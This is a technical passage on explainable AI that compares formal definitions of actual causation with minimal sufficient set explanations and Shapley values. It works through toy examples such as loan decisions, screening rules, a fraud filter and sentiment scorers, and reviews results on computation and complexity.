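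B and C each get 1/2 on the screening document, since only D has to change. D also gets 1/2, since either B or C has to change, and E gets 0. These scores give an auditor more information than a list of causes, but they don't show that D can raise the flag alone and B can't.

*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the measure qualitatively matches how people assign responsibility. However, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) accepts that Suzy's score depends on which settings of the variables are allowed. When her rock arrives first, Chockler and Halpern give her throw a degree of 1/2, because the outcome depends on her throw only if Billy doesn't throw. But if we may hold "Billy hits" at no while Billy throws, nothing has to change from its actual value and Suzy gets 1.

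#### Objections to the modified definition

Beckers raises two cases against the modified definition. In one, five ranch hands vote on whether to go on a round-up. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the other four all vote against the first, the first hand's choice wins. Otherwise, the majority decides. The first two vote for the round-up and the other three vote against it, so they all go.

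Each of the three votes against the round-up is part of a cause of it. If the second voter switches to no, the last four voters agree and the first voter's yes decides the outcome. If one of the three opponents also switches to yes, the last four no longer agree, so the majority decides and the outcome is no. The second vote and an opposing vote therefore meet AC2 together, but neither meets it alone. Halpern agrees that this verdict is wrong and replies that the model should include variables for how the rule reached its result.

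The other case comes from Rosenberg and Glymour. A gang leader shoots someone, and an obedient follower shoots at the same moment because the leader does. Either bullet would have killed the victim. If the leader had not shot, the follower would not have either, and the victim would have lived, so the leader's shot is a but-for cause. Under AC3, the follower's shot is then not even part of a cause. Rosenberg and Glymour call this "a morally intolerable result", though they report that Halpern accepts it.

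When several events would each have been enough to produce an outcome, the cause is the set of all of them, so it can be large. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) gives the example of three arsonists who each drop a match in a forest that one match would burn down. The cause is all three matches together. Likewise, if any one of fifty features were enough to produce a model's output, the cause would be all fifty together.

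### Three kinds of sufficiency

Beckers goes back to the NESS idea and asks what "sufficient" should mean in a causal model. The answer is three notions of increasing strength, which differ in how far other variables may change:

- Some facts are *weakly sufficient* for an outcome if setting them guarantees it in every context, as long as nobody intervenes on anything else.
- They are *strongly sufficient* if they guarantee it through a particular set of intermediate variables, whatever happens to the variables outside that set.
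- They are *directly sufficient* if they guarantee it whatever values all the other variables take.

*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) illustrates the difference with a bank that grants a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. Savings consist of the applicant's initial deposit plus 30% of income. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000 and a total of 250,000, so income and deposit are weakly sufficient for the loan. But if the applicant hears this and spends 20,000 of the savings, the total falls to 150,000 and the bank refuses the loan. Income and deposit are therefore not directly sufficient. They are strongly sufficient through savings, and an explanation that includes savings would show the applicant not to spend them.

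Beckers points out that prime implicants are directly sufficient, because they guarantee the output whatever values the other inputs take. A model with only inputs and an output has no intermediate variables, so strong and direct sufficiency are the same in such a model.

Weak, direct and strong sufficiency give different results in the rock story. Billy's throw is weakly sufficient for the shattering, so the plain NESS test wrongly counts it as a cause. Neither throw is directly sufficient, because someone could catch the rock. Suzy's throw is strongly sufficient through her rock's hit, but Billy's is not, because whether his rock hits depends on whether hers does.

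Beckers therefore defines causes by strong sufficiency. A fact is a cause if it meets two conditions. Together with some other actual facts, it must be strongly sufficient for the outcome through some intermediates. Replacing it with an alternative must also leave a combination that is not sufficient through those intermediates or any subset of them. Under this definition, Suzy's throw is a cause and Billy's is not. On the screening document D, B and C are each causes by themselves. The obedient follower is also a cause, but the three opposing ranch hands are not.

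Beckers also proves that Halpern's modified definition belongs to the same family. It results from using weak sufficiency and requiring it only in the actual context. The earlier Halpern-Pearl definitions don't fit this pattern. So the dispute between counterfactual tests and sufficiency tests is partly about which kind of sufficiency to use.

### Switches and backups

Strong sufficiency runs into trouble with switches. Suppose a switch sends current through one of two circuits, and a light comes on if either circuit has current:

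circuit 1 = switch up

circuit 2 = not switch up

light = circuit 1 or circuit 2

The switch is up, and the light is on through circuit 1. With the switch down, the light would be on through circuit 2. The switch being up is a cause of the light under two definitions, even though it seems only to choose the route. It is a cause under Beckers's definition because the up position is strongly sufficient for the light through circuit 1 and the down position is not. It is also a cause under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, with circuit 2 as the witness, because the light would be off if the switch were down and circuit 2 were held off, as it actually is.

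Beckers gets the expected answer in a similar story, in which an engineer sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, but it would arrive either way. A single variable records which track the train takes, so both choices are sufficient for its arrival through the same intermediate variable. This reasoning doesn't work when each circuit has its own variable.

Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, set out to handle switches and preemption together. They start from the philosopher Ned Hall's distinction between dependence, where the effect would change with the cause, and production, where a cause brings about its effect through a series of steps. Their definition has three conditions:

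- C1: Changing the suspected cause, perhaps together with some other variables, changes the outcome, and no smaller set of these variables can do so. The other variables may take any value, but they have to be ones that the suspected cause does not affect.
- C2: There is a path from the suspected cause to the outcome on which every intermediate variable changes and is itself a cause.
- C3: The alternative value of the suspected cause would not also meet C1 and C2 for the same outcome.

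The switch fails C1 because moving it alone leaves the light on, and neither circuit may be changed separately, since the switch controls both. When the rocks hit together, each throw passes C1 by itself, because the other throw is independent and may be removed. By the same reasoning, D, B and C are separate causes on the screening document.

When Suzy's rock arrives first, removing both throws saves the bottle, and her throw works through her rock's hit. Billy's throw fails C2 because the only path from it runs through his rock's hit, which was absent and stays absent when his throw is removed. Lee and Bareinboim conclude that theirs is the first definition based only on structural equations to classify switches, preemption and overdetermination correctly. Under an earlier definition by Beckers and Joost Vennekens, the switch was not a cause, but neither was Suzy's throw.

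The claim holds for the version of preemption in which both children throw, but not for one in which the backup never starts. Beckers's 2020 paper describes a trainee assassin who shoots a victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses nerve:

supervisor shoots = not trainee shoots

victim dies = trainee shoots or supervisor shoots

The trainee shoots, so the supervisor doesn't. Most people would say that the trainee's shot killed the victim. But Lee and Bareinboim use the same equations, under different names, for a simplified light switch, and the event that corresponds to the shot doesn't count as a cause under their definition. Suzy's throw doesn't count either if Billy sees her throw and holds back. Backup attention heads in transformers can pose a similar problem if they stay inactive while another head performs the task.

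Lee and Bareinboim acknowledge this result and defend it. If two stories have the same equations, no definition that uses only the equations and actual values can distinguish them, so the model must include more information. One remedy is to record who killed the victim, which makes the trainee's shot a but-for cause of "killed by the trainee". Another is to treat the supervisor's choice as a voluntary act and cut its link to the trainee, as some legal reasoning does.

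The first remedy depends on describing outcomes in detail, which the forest fire example gave reason to doubt. Lee and Bareinboim reply that the level of detail should depend on the question being asked. In their example, two clients each send a file to a server that keeps only the first one it receives. Only the first client is a cause if the question is why the server holds that client's file, but both are causes if the question is why it holds a file at all. Questions about a classifier that outputs only a flag are usually of the second kind, for which the remedy is not available.

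Applying any of these definitions to a real network would also take a lot of computation. Lee and Bareinboim tested random models with up to 20 variables. When each variable had at most three direct inputs, their algorithm typically took less than a second, but their implementations of three earlier definitions exceeded a ten-second limit on models with more than about 12 variables.

### Where the definitions agree

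Halpern writes that there is no convincing way to prove any definition the right one, and that the most one can show is that a definition is useful. Beckers is equally doubtful that examples alone can settle the matter, because there are too many of them and people's intuitions differ. The following table applies the main tests to the cases above, using only the inputs and the flag for the screening document:

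| Test | Rocks hit together | Suzy's rock first | Screening document | Light switch | Trainee's shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | Neither | Neither | None | No | No |
| Plain NESS | Both | Both | D, B, C | No | No |
| NESS with chains | Both | Suzy | D, B, C | Yes | Yes |
| Original Halpern-Pearl | Both | Suzy | D, B, C | Yes | Yes |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl | The pair | Suzy | {D, B}, {D, C} | Yes | Yes |
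| Beckers, strong sufficiency | Both | Suzy | D, B, C | Yes | Yes |
| Productive causation | Both | Suzy | D, B, C | No | No |

The last two columns are identical, although intuition gives opposite answers for the switch and the trainee.

Under nearly all the definitions, a but-for cause is a cause. Halpern proves this for all three Halpern-Pearl versions, and Beckers rejects two candidate definitions partly or wholly because they violate it. Every test in the table except the but-for test counts each of two simultaneous throws as a cause of the shattering or part of a cause. Of these tests, all but plain NESS exclude Billy's throw when Suzy's rock arrives first. On the screening document, the same tests exclude E and count B as a cause, some by itself and others only together with D.

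## Whether the members of a minimal sufficient set are causes

For the screening document, the two minimal sufficient sets, {D} and {B, C}, together contain exactly the features that are part of a cause of the flag. This also holds for any model whose inputs vary independently and directly determine the output. It can fail when a network has internal units that switch each other off, or when one input influences another. Features here are input variables, and causes are actual causes under Halpern's modified definition unless stated otherwise.

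### A theorem for independent inputs

Halpern calls a set of features a sufficient cause of an output if it meets two requirements. It has to be a minimal sufficient set, and at least one of its members has to be part of an actual cause. Checking the second requirement directly means searching through many combinations of changes and witnesses. In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern prove that this search is unnecessary under four conditions:

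- The inputs are independent, so changing some of them leaves the others as they were.
- Every combination of input values is possible.
- The inputs include everything that feeds directly into the output.
- Some setting of the inputs would change the output.

The proof starts with input features that alter the output when all of them are changed, but not when only some are. Together, these features form an actual cause. At least one of them must belong to the sufficient set, because otherwise that set would keep its actual values and guarantee the original output.

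For image classifiers, Chockler and Halpern treat each pixel as an input and the whole network as one equation that computes the label. The pixels are then independent, any image is possible, and only the pixels affect the label.

The theorem guarantees only that at least one member of the set is part of a cause, so it alone does not exclude a ten-feature explanation in which nine features had nothing to do with the output. A slightly longer argument rules this out.

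### Every member is part of a cause

A model is called flat here if it meets the first three conditions. A minimal contrastive set is a set of features that can alter the output when all of them change, but not when only some of them do. In a flat model, the minimal contrastive sets are exactly the actual causes. Witnesses make no difference, because holding an independent input at its actual value is the same as leaving it alone.

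Every sufficient set shares at least one feature with every minimal contrastive set. If they shared none, changing the values of the features in the contrastive set could alter the output while the sufficient set stayed fixed, which contradicts sufficiency. The rest of the proof uses this fact twice.

Every feature F in a minimal sufficient set S also belongs to a minimal contrastive set. Without F, S is no longer sufficient, so some change to F and the features outside S alters the output. The changed features must include a minimal contrastive set K. Because S is sufficient, changing only features outside S cannot alter the output, so K contains F.

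Conversely, every feature F in a minimal contrastive set K belongs to some minimal sufficient set. Let T consist of F and all the features outside K. The features missing from T are the rest of K, and changing those alone cannot alter the output because K is minimal, so T is sufficient. T therefore contains a minimal sufficient set. This set must share a feature with K, and F is the only member of K in T, so the set contains F.

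A feature is therefore part of some actual cause exactly when it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. Researchers in formal explanation call this relation a duality and usually credit it to Alexey Ignatiev and co-authors. So in a flat model, being part of a cause is equivalent to passing the plain NESS test and to being relevant in Huang and colleagues' sense. Every member of a minimal sufficient set is part of a cause, but a single set may omit other features that are also part of a cause.

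The screening document shows both halves. If B is released from {B, C}, so that only C stays fixed, removing D and B clears the flag. B therefore belongs to {D, B}, one of the two causes. Releasing C instead leads to {D, C}, and releasing D from {D} can lead to either cause. E is in neither, because no minimal change needs it.

The result also explains an example in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026). A small network classifies a loan applicant as high risk from five yes-or-no features. If the features are independent, the classification has three causes, each a pair of features: income and expenses, income and unsecured exposure, and expenses and unsecured exposure. The minimal sufficient sets are the same three pairs. This follows from the duality, though the paper presents it as a coincidence. Changing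 any two of the three features can flip the classification, but changing only one cannot, so fixing any two is enough to keep the classification the same.

Being part of a cause is still weaker than being a whole cause. D is the entire explanation {D}, but removing it leaves the flag in place. Chockler and Halpern discuss an election with three independent voters in which one vote is enough to win. By Halpern's definition, each vote for the candidate explains the victory by itself. Mothilal and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which an explanation has to contain a whole cause in every situation where it applies. The only explanation is then all three votes together, which Chockler and Halpern find unintuitive. But unlike the single-vote explanation, it lists enough votes to reverse the result, which is a practical advantage.

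### Blank and random tests give a weaker guarantee

The proof relies on the every-value test. With a blank baseline, a minimal sufficient set can include a feature that is part of no cause. Suppose an email filter blocks any message that contains a link, and also any message that mentions a prize and does not come from a known sender:

block = link or (prize and not known sender)

A filter blocks a message from a known sender that contains a link and mentions a prize. If we keep the prize and blank out everything else, including the known sender and the link, the filter still blocks the message, so {prize} is a minimal sufficient set against this baseline. In the actual message, however, removing the link alone would have let the message through, and no cause of the block includes the prize. Under the every-value test, the only minimal sufficient set is {link}.

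The blank removes something that counted against the output, as it did with debt in the small loan model. The guarantee would still hold if the model were monotonic, but nobody has shown that the networks SIS and ReX explain are monotonic, so their sets don't have the guarantee.

Probabilistic sufficiency has a similar problem. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, a classifier takes images with an odd number of pixels, each black or white. It labels an image 0 if the number of black pixels, not counting the first pixel, is even, except that an all-white image gets the label 1. Suppose this number is even in 90% of images. Fixing the first pixel to black rules out the exception, so the label is 0 with a probability of exactly 90%. Leaving the first pixel free makes the probability slightly lower. At a threshold of 90%, the first pixel is therefore a minimal sufficient set by itself.

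Now take an image in which the first pixel and two others are black. Changing any pixel except the first makes the count odd and flips the label, while changing the first doesn't affect it. The first pixel therefore isn't part of any cause, even though it is the whole explanation. Chockler and Halpern call the example "somewhat contrived", and it does depend on a threshold that happens to fall in a tiny gap, but it shows that their theorem doesn't extend to explanations that only have to hold with high probability.

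If a verifier has checked a set only against small changes, the duality still applies, but only to changes of that size. Each member is then part of a cause in the sense that some small joint change including it would alter the output. A feature in no such set could still affect the output if it changed by more.

### Two networks with the same outputs

A flat model leaves out everything between the inputs and the output. For example, two small networks could both implement the screening rule with one inner unit, R, and raise the flag if D or R is on. In the first network, R computes max(0, B + C − 1), so it turns on when B and C are both present. In the second, R computes max(0, B + C − D − 1), so it turns on only when B and C are present and D is absent. The networks differ only in the weight from D to R.

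They give the same answer on all sixteen inputs. On the document with all four features, they compare as follows:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| R turns on if | B and C | B and C and not D |
| R on this document | On | Off |
| Minimal sufficient sets | {D} and {B, C} | {D} and {B, C} |
| Causes among the inputs | {D, B} and {D, C} | {D} |

In the first network, R is on and would keep the flag up if D were removed. Clearing the flag requires removing D together with B or C. In the second network, D keeps R off. With R as the witness, D is a cause by itself and neither B nor C is part of any cause, just as in the program that checks D first.

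A method that returns {B, C} for the second network has found a correct minimal sufficient set, but neither B nor C helped cause the flag. No explanation built only from inputs and outputs can avoid this, because it must treat the two networks alike.

The theorem's third condition fails here because R feeds directly into the output but is not one of the inputs. Counting R as an input would violate the first condition, because R depends on the other inputs. The first network also fails the third condition, but its causes and minimal sufficient sets still match, so violating the condition removes the theorem's guarantee but doesn't always produce a wrong answer. Any network with a hidden layer violates the third condition if its hidden units count as variables, so the theorem applies to real networks only if we treat the whole computation as a single equation, as Chockler and Halpern do.

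They describe a similar structure among the inputs. Two pixels are coupled so that turning on the first switches off the second, even if the second has power. An explanation tool would correctly report the first pixel, because the second is visibly off in the image. In the screening network, B and C are both visible in the input, but the unit that D has switched off is not.

#### A bank that never checked the credit score

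*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that works in the same way. The bank checks men's credit scores but rejects women without checking theirs. Alice, who has bad credit, applies for a loan, and the bank turns her down.

To an outside observer, the bank rejects anyone who is a woman or has bad credit. Alice's rejection therefore has two minimal sufficient sets, {woman} and {bad credit}. But she never failed a credit check. If we hold that fact fixed and change Alice's gender to male, the bank grants the loan, so her gender is a cause by itself. Her credit is not part of any cause, because no witness exists for it.

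Her bad credit was sufficient for the decision, but an explanation that cites only her bad credit would be wrong about what happened. The fairness test that Sonna and colleagues used would also wrongly class the decision as unbiased, because {bad credit} does not include gender.

#### A cause in no minimal sufficient set

Inner structure can also hide a cause completely. In *Causal Explanations and XAI*, Beckers describes a hiring process with two reviewers. Billy rejects religious applicants, Cindy rejects applicants who aren't religious, and one rejection rules an applicant out. Nobody gets the job, whatever their religion, so the only minimal sufficient set is empty.

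A religious applicant nevertheless fails because Billy objects to religion. If Cindy's decision is held fixed and the applicant is not religious, neither reviewer rejects the application. Religion is therefore a cause under both Halpern's and Beckers's definitions. It is not a cause under Lee and Bareinboim's productive causation, because the equations match those of the light switch. Beckers uses the case to argue that fairness tests should look for actual causes along unfair paths. This process would pass a test that changes the applicant's religion and checks whether the outcome changes.

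In the second screening network, a minimal sufficient set contains features that caused nothing, while in the hiring process, a complete list of minimal sufficient sets omits a feature that caused the rejection.

### Inputs that depend on one another

The inputs to a real decision are seldom independent. Higher income usually leads to higher savings, for example, and one medical finding can rule out another. Beckers proves that weak, strong and direct sufficiency coincide if one assumes independence, although they normally differ in how far other variables may change.

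Weak sufficiency lets background circumstances vary, while direct sufficiency also lets someone set every other variable by hand. If no input affects another, the background circumstances can already produce every combination that someone could set by hand, so the two tests cover the same cases. The choice of witness also no longer matters, because changing one input leaves the others at their actual values whether or not anyone holds them there.

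When the inputs are independent, a feature is a cause under Beckers's definition exactly when it belongs to a minimal sufficient set. So in a flat model, Beckers's and Halpern's definitions pick out the same features, though a feature that is a cause under Beckers's definition may be only part of a cause under Halpern's.

#### The safety deposit box

Beckers's loan example shows what can go wrong without independence. A bank requires income plus five times savings to exceed 225,000. Customers take out a safety deposit box if their savings exceed 1,000,000, so every applicant with a box gets a loan. A model trained on past applicants might learn to approve anyone with a box, whatever the other inputs.

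Having a box would then be sufficient for the model's approval, and the anchors method could return it as an explanation. But someone who took out a box to get a loan might not get one, because the box adds nothing to their income or savings. Savings of 45,001, by contrast, guarantee a loan regardless of income.

The box is part of a cause of the model's prediction, because the model responds to it, but it is not a cause of the bank's decision. An auditor who wants to know what the model uses can vary the inputs independently and ignore how they are linked in the world. Those links matter if the auditor wants to know what would have happened to the applicant.

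They can also change the answer to that question. Suppose the bank rejects an applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000. If savings stay fixed, the applicant needs an income of just over 100,000. But in Beckers's model, 30% of income goes into savings, so an income of just over 85,000 is enough. The lower figure is correct only if the applicant doesn't spend the extra savings.

Ignoring the links between inputs causes problems even for an auditor who cares only about the model, because some combinations of inputs may be impossible, such as good credit together with a failed credit check. Urbaniak and colleagues show that SHAP, a popular method for dividing a prediction among features, can average over this combination in their bank example. The bank's rules define no outcome for it, so the SHAP scores are undefined. A trained network would return some answer, but nothing in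 its training would have shaped that answer.

#### A sufficient feature that is part of no cause

When features depend on one another, a member of a minimal sufficient set may not be a cause. An abstract example from Chockler and Halpern can be adapted to a bank. Customers with a high salary automatically receive a "preferred" tag, and the bank approves anyone who has a high salary or the tag. An applicant has both.

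The tag is a minimal sufficient set for approval. Removing it does not change the decision, because the salary remains. Removing the salary also removes the tag, and the applicant is denied the loan. The salary is therefore a cause by itself, so no minimal cause can contain both the salary and the tag.

Under Beckers's definition, by contrast, the tag is a cause because it guarantees approval whatever happens to the salary. The two definitions agree on flat models, so an auditor can often ignore the choice between them. But when inputs depend on each other, whether the tag was a cause is partly a matter of definition.

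### Computing every cause with dependent inputs

Strobel and colleagues developed an algorithm that finds all the minimal causes of a network's output, under Halpern's modified definition, when the inputs depend on each other. It needs the trained network and a causal model of how the input features affect one another. Every feature must be binary.

The algorithm tests candidate causes from smallest to largest and skips any that contain a cause it has already found. For each candidate, it flips the candidate's features. Every other feature can then either respond to the change or stay at its actual value as a witness, so 20 other features give about a million combinations.

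To avoid trying them all, the algorithm first leaves these choices open and computes a range that must contain the network's output whatever the choices are. If every output in the range would preserve the decision, the candidate is not a cause. If every output would change the decision, the candidate is a cause. If the range contains outputs of both kinds, the algorithm takes one of the choices, fixes it each way, and computes a narrower range for each.

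In one example, a network gives a loan applicant a risk score of 0.66, where 0.5 or more means high risk. The applicant has a high income, high expenses and negative cashflow, but no guarantor and no unsecured exposure. Flipping high expenses lowers the score to 0.41, so high expenses are a cause. Flipping negative cashflow brings the score below 0.5 only if unsecured exposure is held fixed as a witness, because otherwise unsecured exposure changes too and the applicant stays high-risk.

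The only minimal sufficient set here consists of the same two features. Strobel and colleagues argue that it doesn't show that either feature alone could flip the decision. That is true for someone who doesn't know whether others exist. But in a flat model with only one minimal sufficient set, each member of that set must be a cause by itself.

The researchers tested the algorithm on random causal models and on networks trained on data from those models, with a limit of 180 seconds per run. It finished every run with up to 28 features. A brute-force search did so only up to 20 features, where its median time was 92 seconds, compared with 5.8 seconds for the new algorithm. Of the 115 runs that the algorithm completed, 68.7% had more than one minimal cause and 18.3% had none.

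When they removed the links between features and ran the search again, it found 59% more causes but only a third of the true minimal ones. Of all the causes found, 74.3% did change the output under the true causal model but were larger than necessary. For instance, raising someone's income may also change their expenses, so changing income alone may be enough even where the search found that both had to change. Another 5.0% did not change the output once the features could affect each other.

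In a case study of SNAP, the largest food-assistance program in the United States, a network used 20 features to predict which households' eligibility decisions contained errors. Ten of these features follow from the other ten under federal rules. Treating all 20 as independent raised the median number of causes from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the causes found this way were spurious. The study covered only 11 distinct household profiles, and the network was barely more accurate than always guessing the more common answer (62.8% against 60.3%). The figures are therefore better evidence of the effect of ignoring dependence than of what causes errors in SNAP.

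The guarantee of finding every cause depends on the accuracy of the causal model, and Strobel and colleagues simplified theirs by leaving out deductions and state waivers. The search time can still grow exponentially with the number of features. The network, however large, enters the causal model as a single equation, so the algorithm would give the same answer for both screening networks. It could distinguish them only if R were part of the causal model.

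### Estimating causes by sampling

Urbaniak and colleagues give up exactness to handle larger models, uncertain mechanisms and variables with more than two values. Their method, probabilistic causal impact, gives each feature a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. For each sample, it randomly chooses a group of witnesses and a group of suspected causes that includes the feature. It then runs the causal model twice, holding the witnesses at their actual values in both runs. The suspected causes keep their actual values in the first run and take different ones in the second.

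With a yes-or-no outcome, a sample counts in the feature's favor if the outcome stays the same in the first run and changes in the second. The score is an average over many samples. Halpern's definition requires only one witness that reveals the dependence, whereas this score reflects how often randomly chosen witnesses reveal it.

The researchers try this on a version of the bank that runs credit checks on 20% of women and 90% of men, and rejects everyone it doesn't check. With no witnesses, Alice's credit scores higher than her gender, 0.240 against 0.210. When the method is allowed to hold "failed a credit check" fixed as a witness, gender scores higher, 0.263 against 0.199. SHAP ranks credit first, with 0.174 against 0.107 for gender.

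The gap between 0.263 and 0.199 is small for a case in which the bank probably never looked at Alice's credit. Urbaniak and colleagues want credit to keep some responsibility, because the bank might have checked it. But the model's probabilities imply that about 78% of credit's responsibility score comes from samples in which the bank would not have checked Alice's credit had she remained a woman, and the method changed her gender along with her credit. In those samples, credit gains responsibility from being in the same group as gender, the feature that made the difference. The minimality condition in Halpern's definition prevents this.

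The method did well on simple tests of redundancy. In a synthetic model that included overdetermination, preemption and irrelevant variables, the differences between scores matched actual causation in all ten checks. On larger models with a 60-minute limit, plain exact enumeration ran out of time at 17 variables. Sampling continued to between 73 and 145 variables, depending on the test, and still identified the right causes 85% of the time with 89 variables. Strobel and colleagues' pruned search is also exact and can handle more than 17 variables, at least for yes-or-no features.

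Urbaniak and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a feature's score is positive exactly when the feature is an actual cause. This result holds for the exact average, but an estimate from limited samples can miss a rare witness. In the worst case, finding that witness takes as much work as enumeration. For the second screening network, the method could show that D by itself caused the flag only if the analyst had listed R as a possible witness. When the decisive witness is rare or unlisted, a score near zero is weak evidence that the feature played no part.

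## When one output has several minimal sufficient sets

Suppose a fraud filter checks each payment for 20 warning signs and blocks the payment if at least 10 are present. If a payment shows all 20, any 10 of them are enough to block it and 9 never are, so each of the 184,756 possible groups of 10 is a minimal sufficient set.

A rule that fires when any k of n inputs are present has n!/(k!(n − k)!) minimal sufficient sets when all n are present. The number grows with each input beyond the k required. When k is 10, a payment with 10 signs has one set, a payment with 11 signs has 11, and a payment with 15 signs has 3,003.

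All these sets have the same size, so asking for the smallest does not narrow the choice. A tool that returns one of the 184,756 leaves out ten signs that play the same role as the ten it lists. Someone who wants to avoid mentioning up to ten particular signs can always find a correct explanation without them.

No rule with 20 inputs can have more minimal sets than this one. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, derive this limit from a theorem about families of sets in which no set contains another. Their example is a classifier that checks whether at least half the pixels are green, applied to an all-green image. For an image of 49 patches, the limit is about 63 trillion minimal sets. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that one input to a decision tree, a type of model often considered easy to read,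 can also have exponentially many minimal sets, even if we count only the smallest.

A rule such as "at least 10 of these 20" can be much shorter than the list of sets it implies. In *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, Darwiche and Ji (2022) use a single formula, called the complete reason, from which all the minimal sets for an output follow. For the screening document, the formula is "D or (B and C)". They derive such formulas directly for decision trees and decision graphs. For a neural network, someone would first have to find the formula, and it might not be short.

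### Shapley values and the word "nice"

In *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020) wrote small models that score reviews by known rules, so anyone can check an explanation against them. The first model returns 0.9 if a film review contains "very good". Otherwise it returns 0.7 for "nice", 0.6 for "good", and 0 if it finds none of these.

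The review "The movie was good, it was actually nice" scores 0.7. It still scores 0.7 if we delete everything except "nice", so {nice} is the minimal sufficient set. "Good" is not in it, because "good" alone scores only 0.6.

Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors, give a different answer. Start with an empty input, add the features one at a time and record how much each one changes the output. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. For feature i out of n features, with v(S) as the output when only the features in S are present, the formula is

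φᵢ = Σ |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

In the first review, "nice" adds 0.7 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes after "good", so its value is 0.4. "Good" adds 0.6 if it comes first and nothing if it comes after "nice", so its value is 0.3.

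The second review is "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", which scores 0.9. Its three important words can arrive in six orders:

| Order | Added by "nice" | Added by "good" | Added by "very" |
|---|---|---|---|
| nice, good, very | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| nice, very, good | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| good, nice, very | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| good, very, nice | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| very, nice, good | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
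| very, good, nice | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Average | 0.367 | 0.417 | 0.116 |

The minimal sufficient set is {very, good}. It excludes "nice", although the Shapley value of "nice" is three times that of "very". Camburu and colleagues regard both the minimal sufficient set and the Shapley values as correct explanations. The program found "very good" and did not check for "nice", so "nice" did not contribute to the score. But if "good" had been absent, the score would have been 0.7 with "nice" and 0 without it.

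The minimal sets also depend on which scores count as the same output. If any score of at least 0.7 counts, the review has two minimal sets, {very, good} and {nice}. If any score above 0 counts, the sets are {good} and {nice}, and "very" is no longer in either.

For the screening document, with absent features as the baseline, the Shapley values are 2/3 for D, 1/6 each for B and C, and 0 for E. Unlike the explanation {D}, they distinguish B from E. But they depend only on inputs and outputs, so they can't show whether the program read B.

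#### Where each kind of explanation misleads

For the first review, the minimal set shows whether the model needed both "nice" and "good" or could have managed with one, which the Shapley values of 0.4 and 0.3 don't show. Shapley values also average over inputs on which the model may behave quite differently than it does on the real one. Another of the models scores only the smell of a beer, and attaches each opinion word to the nearest visible aspect. It gives "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell" a score of −0.3 because of "peculiar". When "Tastes" is hidden, the model attaches "horrible" to the smell instead. As a result, "Tastes" gets a Shapley value of 0.26, twice the size of the value for "peculiar" (−0.13), even though the model ignores taste. The minimal set correctly contains only "peculiar" and "smell".

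In *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025) cite a more general result, that a feature in some minimal set can have a Shapley value of zero, while a feature in no minimal set can have a nonzero one. Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, so most tools estimate them. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) studies how the results for a single query can vary between runs of the same procedure.

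Minimal sets can omit evidence that cancels out. A third model adds up the scores for all aspects of a beer. "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste" scores 1 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 1. The explanation {amazing, appearance} omits the smell and the taste, although the model uses both, because the test hides them at the same time. With only the good smell hidden, the score would fall to 0.4, so a test that tried every combination of hidden words would keep the smell in the set. The Shapley values give "good" 0.40 and "bad" −0.23, but don't show that the smell and the taste cancel exactly. Camburu and colleagues suggest giving users both kinds of explanation.

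Returning several minimal sets helps only if the method can find sets that overlap. "Tastes good, refreshing" gets a taste score of 0.6, and its minimal sets are {Tastes, good} and {Tastes, refreshing}. The SIS method never returns two sets that share a feature, so it can find only one of these. On the payment with 20 warning signs, SIS would return two sets of ten, which together include every sign. If the filter required 11 signs instead of 10, SIS would return one set and leave out nine equally important signs.

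### Necessary, relevant and irrelevant features

An alternative to listing the sets is to ask whether a feature is in all of them (necessary), at least one (relevant) or none (irrelevant). In the last example, "tastes" is necessary, while "good" and "refreshing" are relevant but not necessary. In the fraud filter, all 20 signs are relevant but none is necessary.

Testing whether a feature is necessary takes little compute, because a feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone can change the output. Capdevielle and Cifuentes prove that if changing a feature alone never changes the output, the other features are sufficient together, so some minimal set leaves this one out. The test therefore needs one model run for each alternative value of the feature. For a neural network with 20 yes-or-no inputs, 20 extra runs find every necessary feature. A continuous input has infinitely many values,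 so the test can't try them all, but in a decision tree it is enough to try one value between each pair of neighboring thresholds.

The same runs show whether a reported set is the only minimal one. If all its members are necessary, every sufficient set contains them all, so no other set is minimal. If any member is unnecessary, another minimal set exists without it. For an explanation with five yes-or-no features, five extra runs therefore show whether other minimal sets exist, but not how many. A search can find one by starting with the unnecessary feature left out. *ExplAIner* (2026), a language for querying classifiers, has a formula for this kind of search, which specifies a minimal set among the sufficient sets that do not contain the first explanation.

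Relevance is usually much harder to decide, as results from Huang and colleagues and Capdevielle and Cifuentes show:

| Question about one output | Type of model | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Is this feature necessary? | Any, if features have few values | One run per alternative value |
| Is this feature relevant? | Decision tree | Polynomial time |
| Is this feature relevant? | Monotonic classifier | NP-hard |
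| Is this feature relevant? | Neural network or random forest | In Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains NP |
| Do these features all appear together in some minimal set? | Decision tree | NP-complete |
| How many minimal sets contain this feature? | Decision tree | #P-complete |

It is easier to show that B is relevant than that it is irrelevant, because finding one sufficient set that stops being sufficient without B is enough to show relevance. An auditor who hopes to clear a model of using B has to show irrelevance, which means ruling out every such set.

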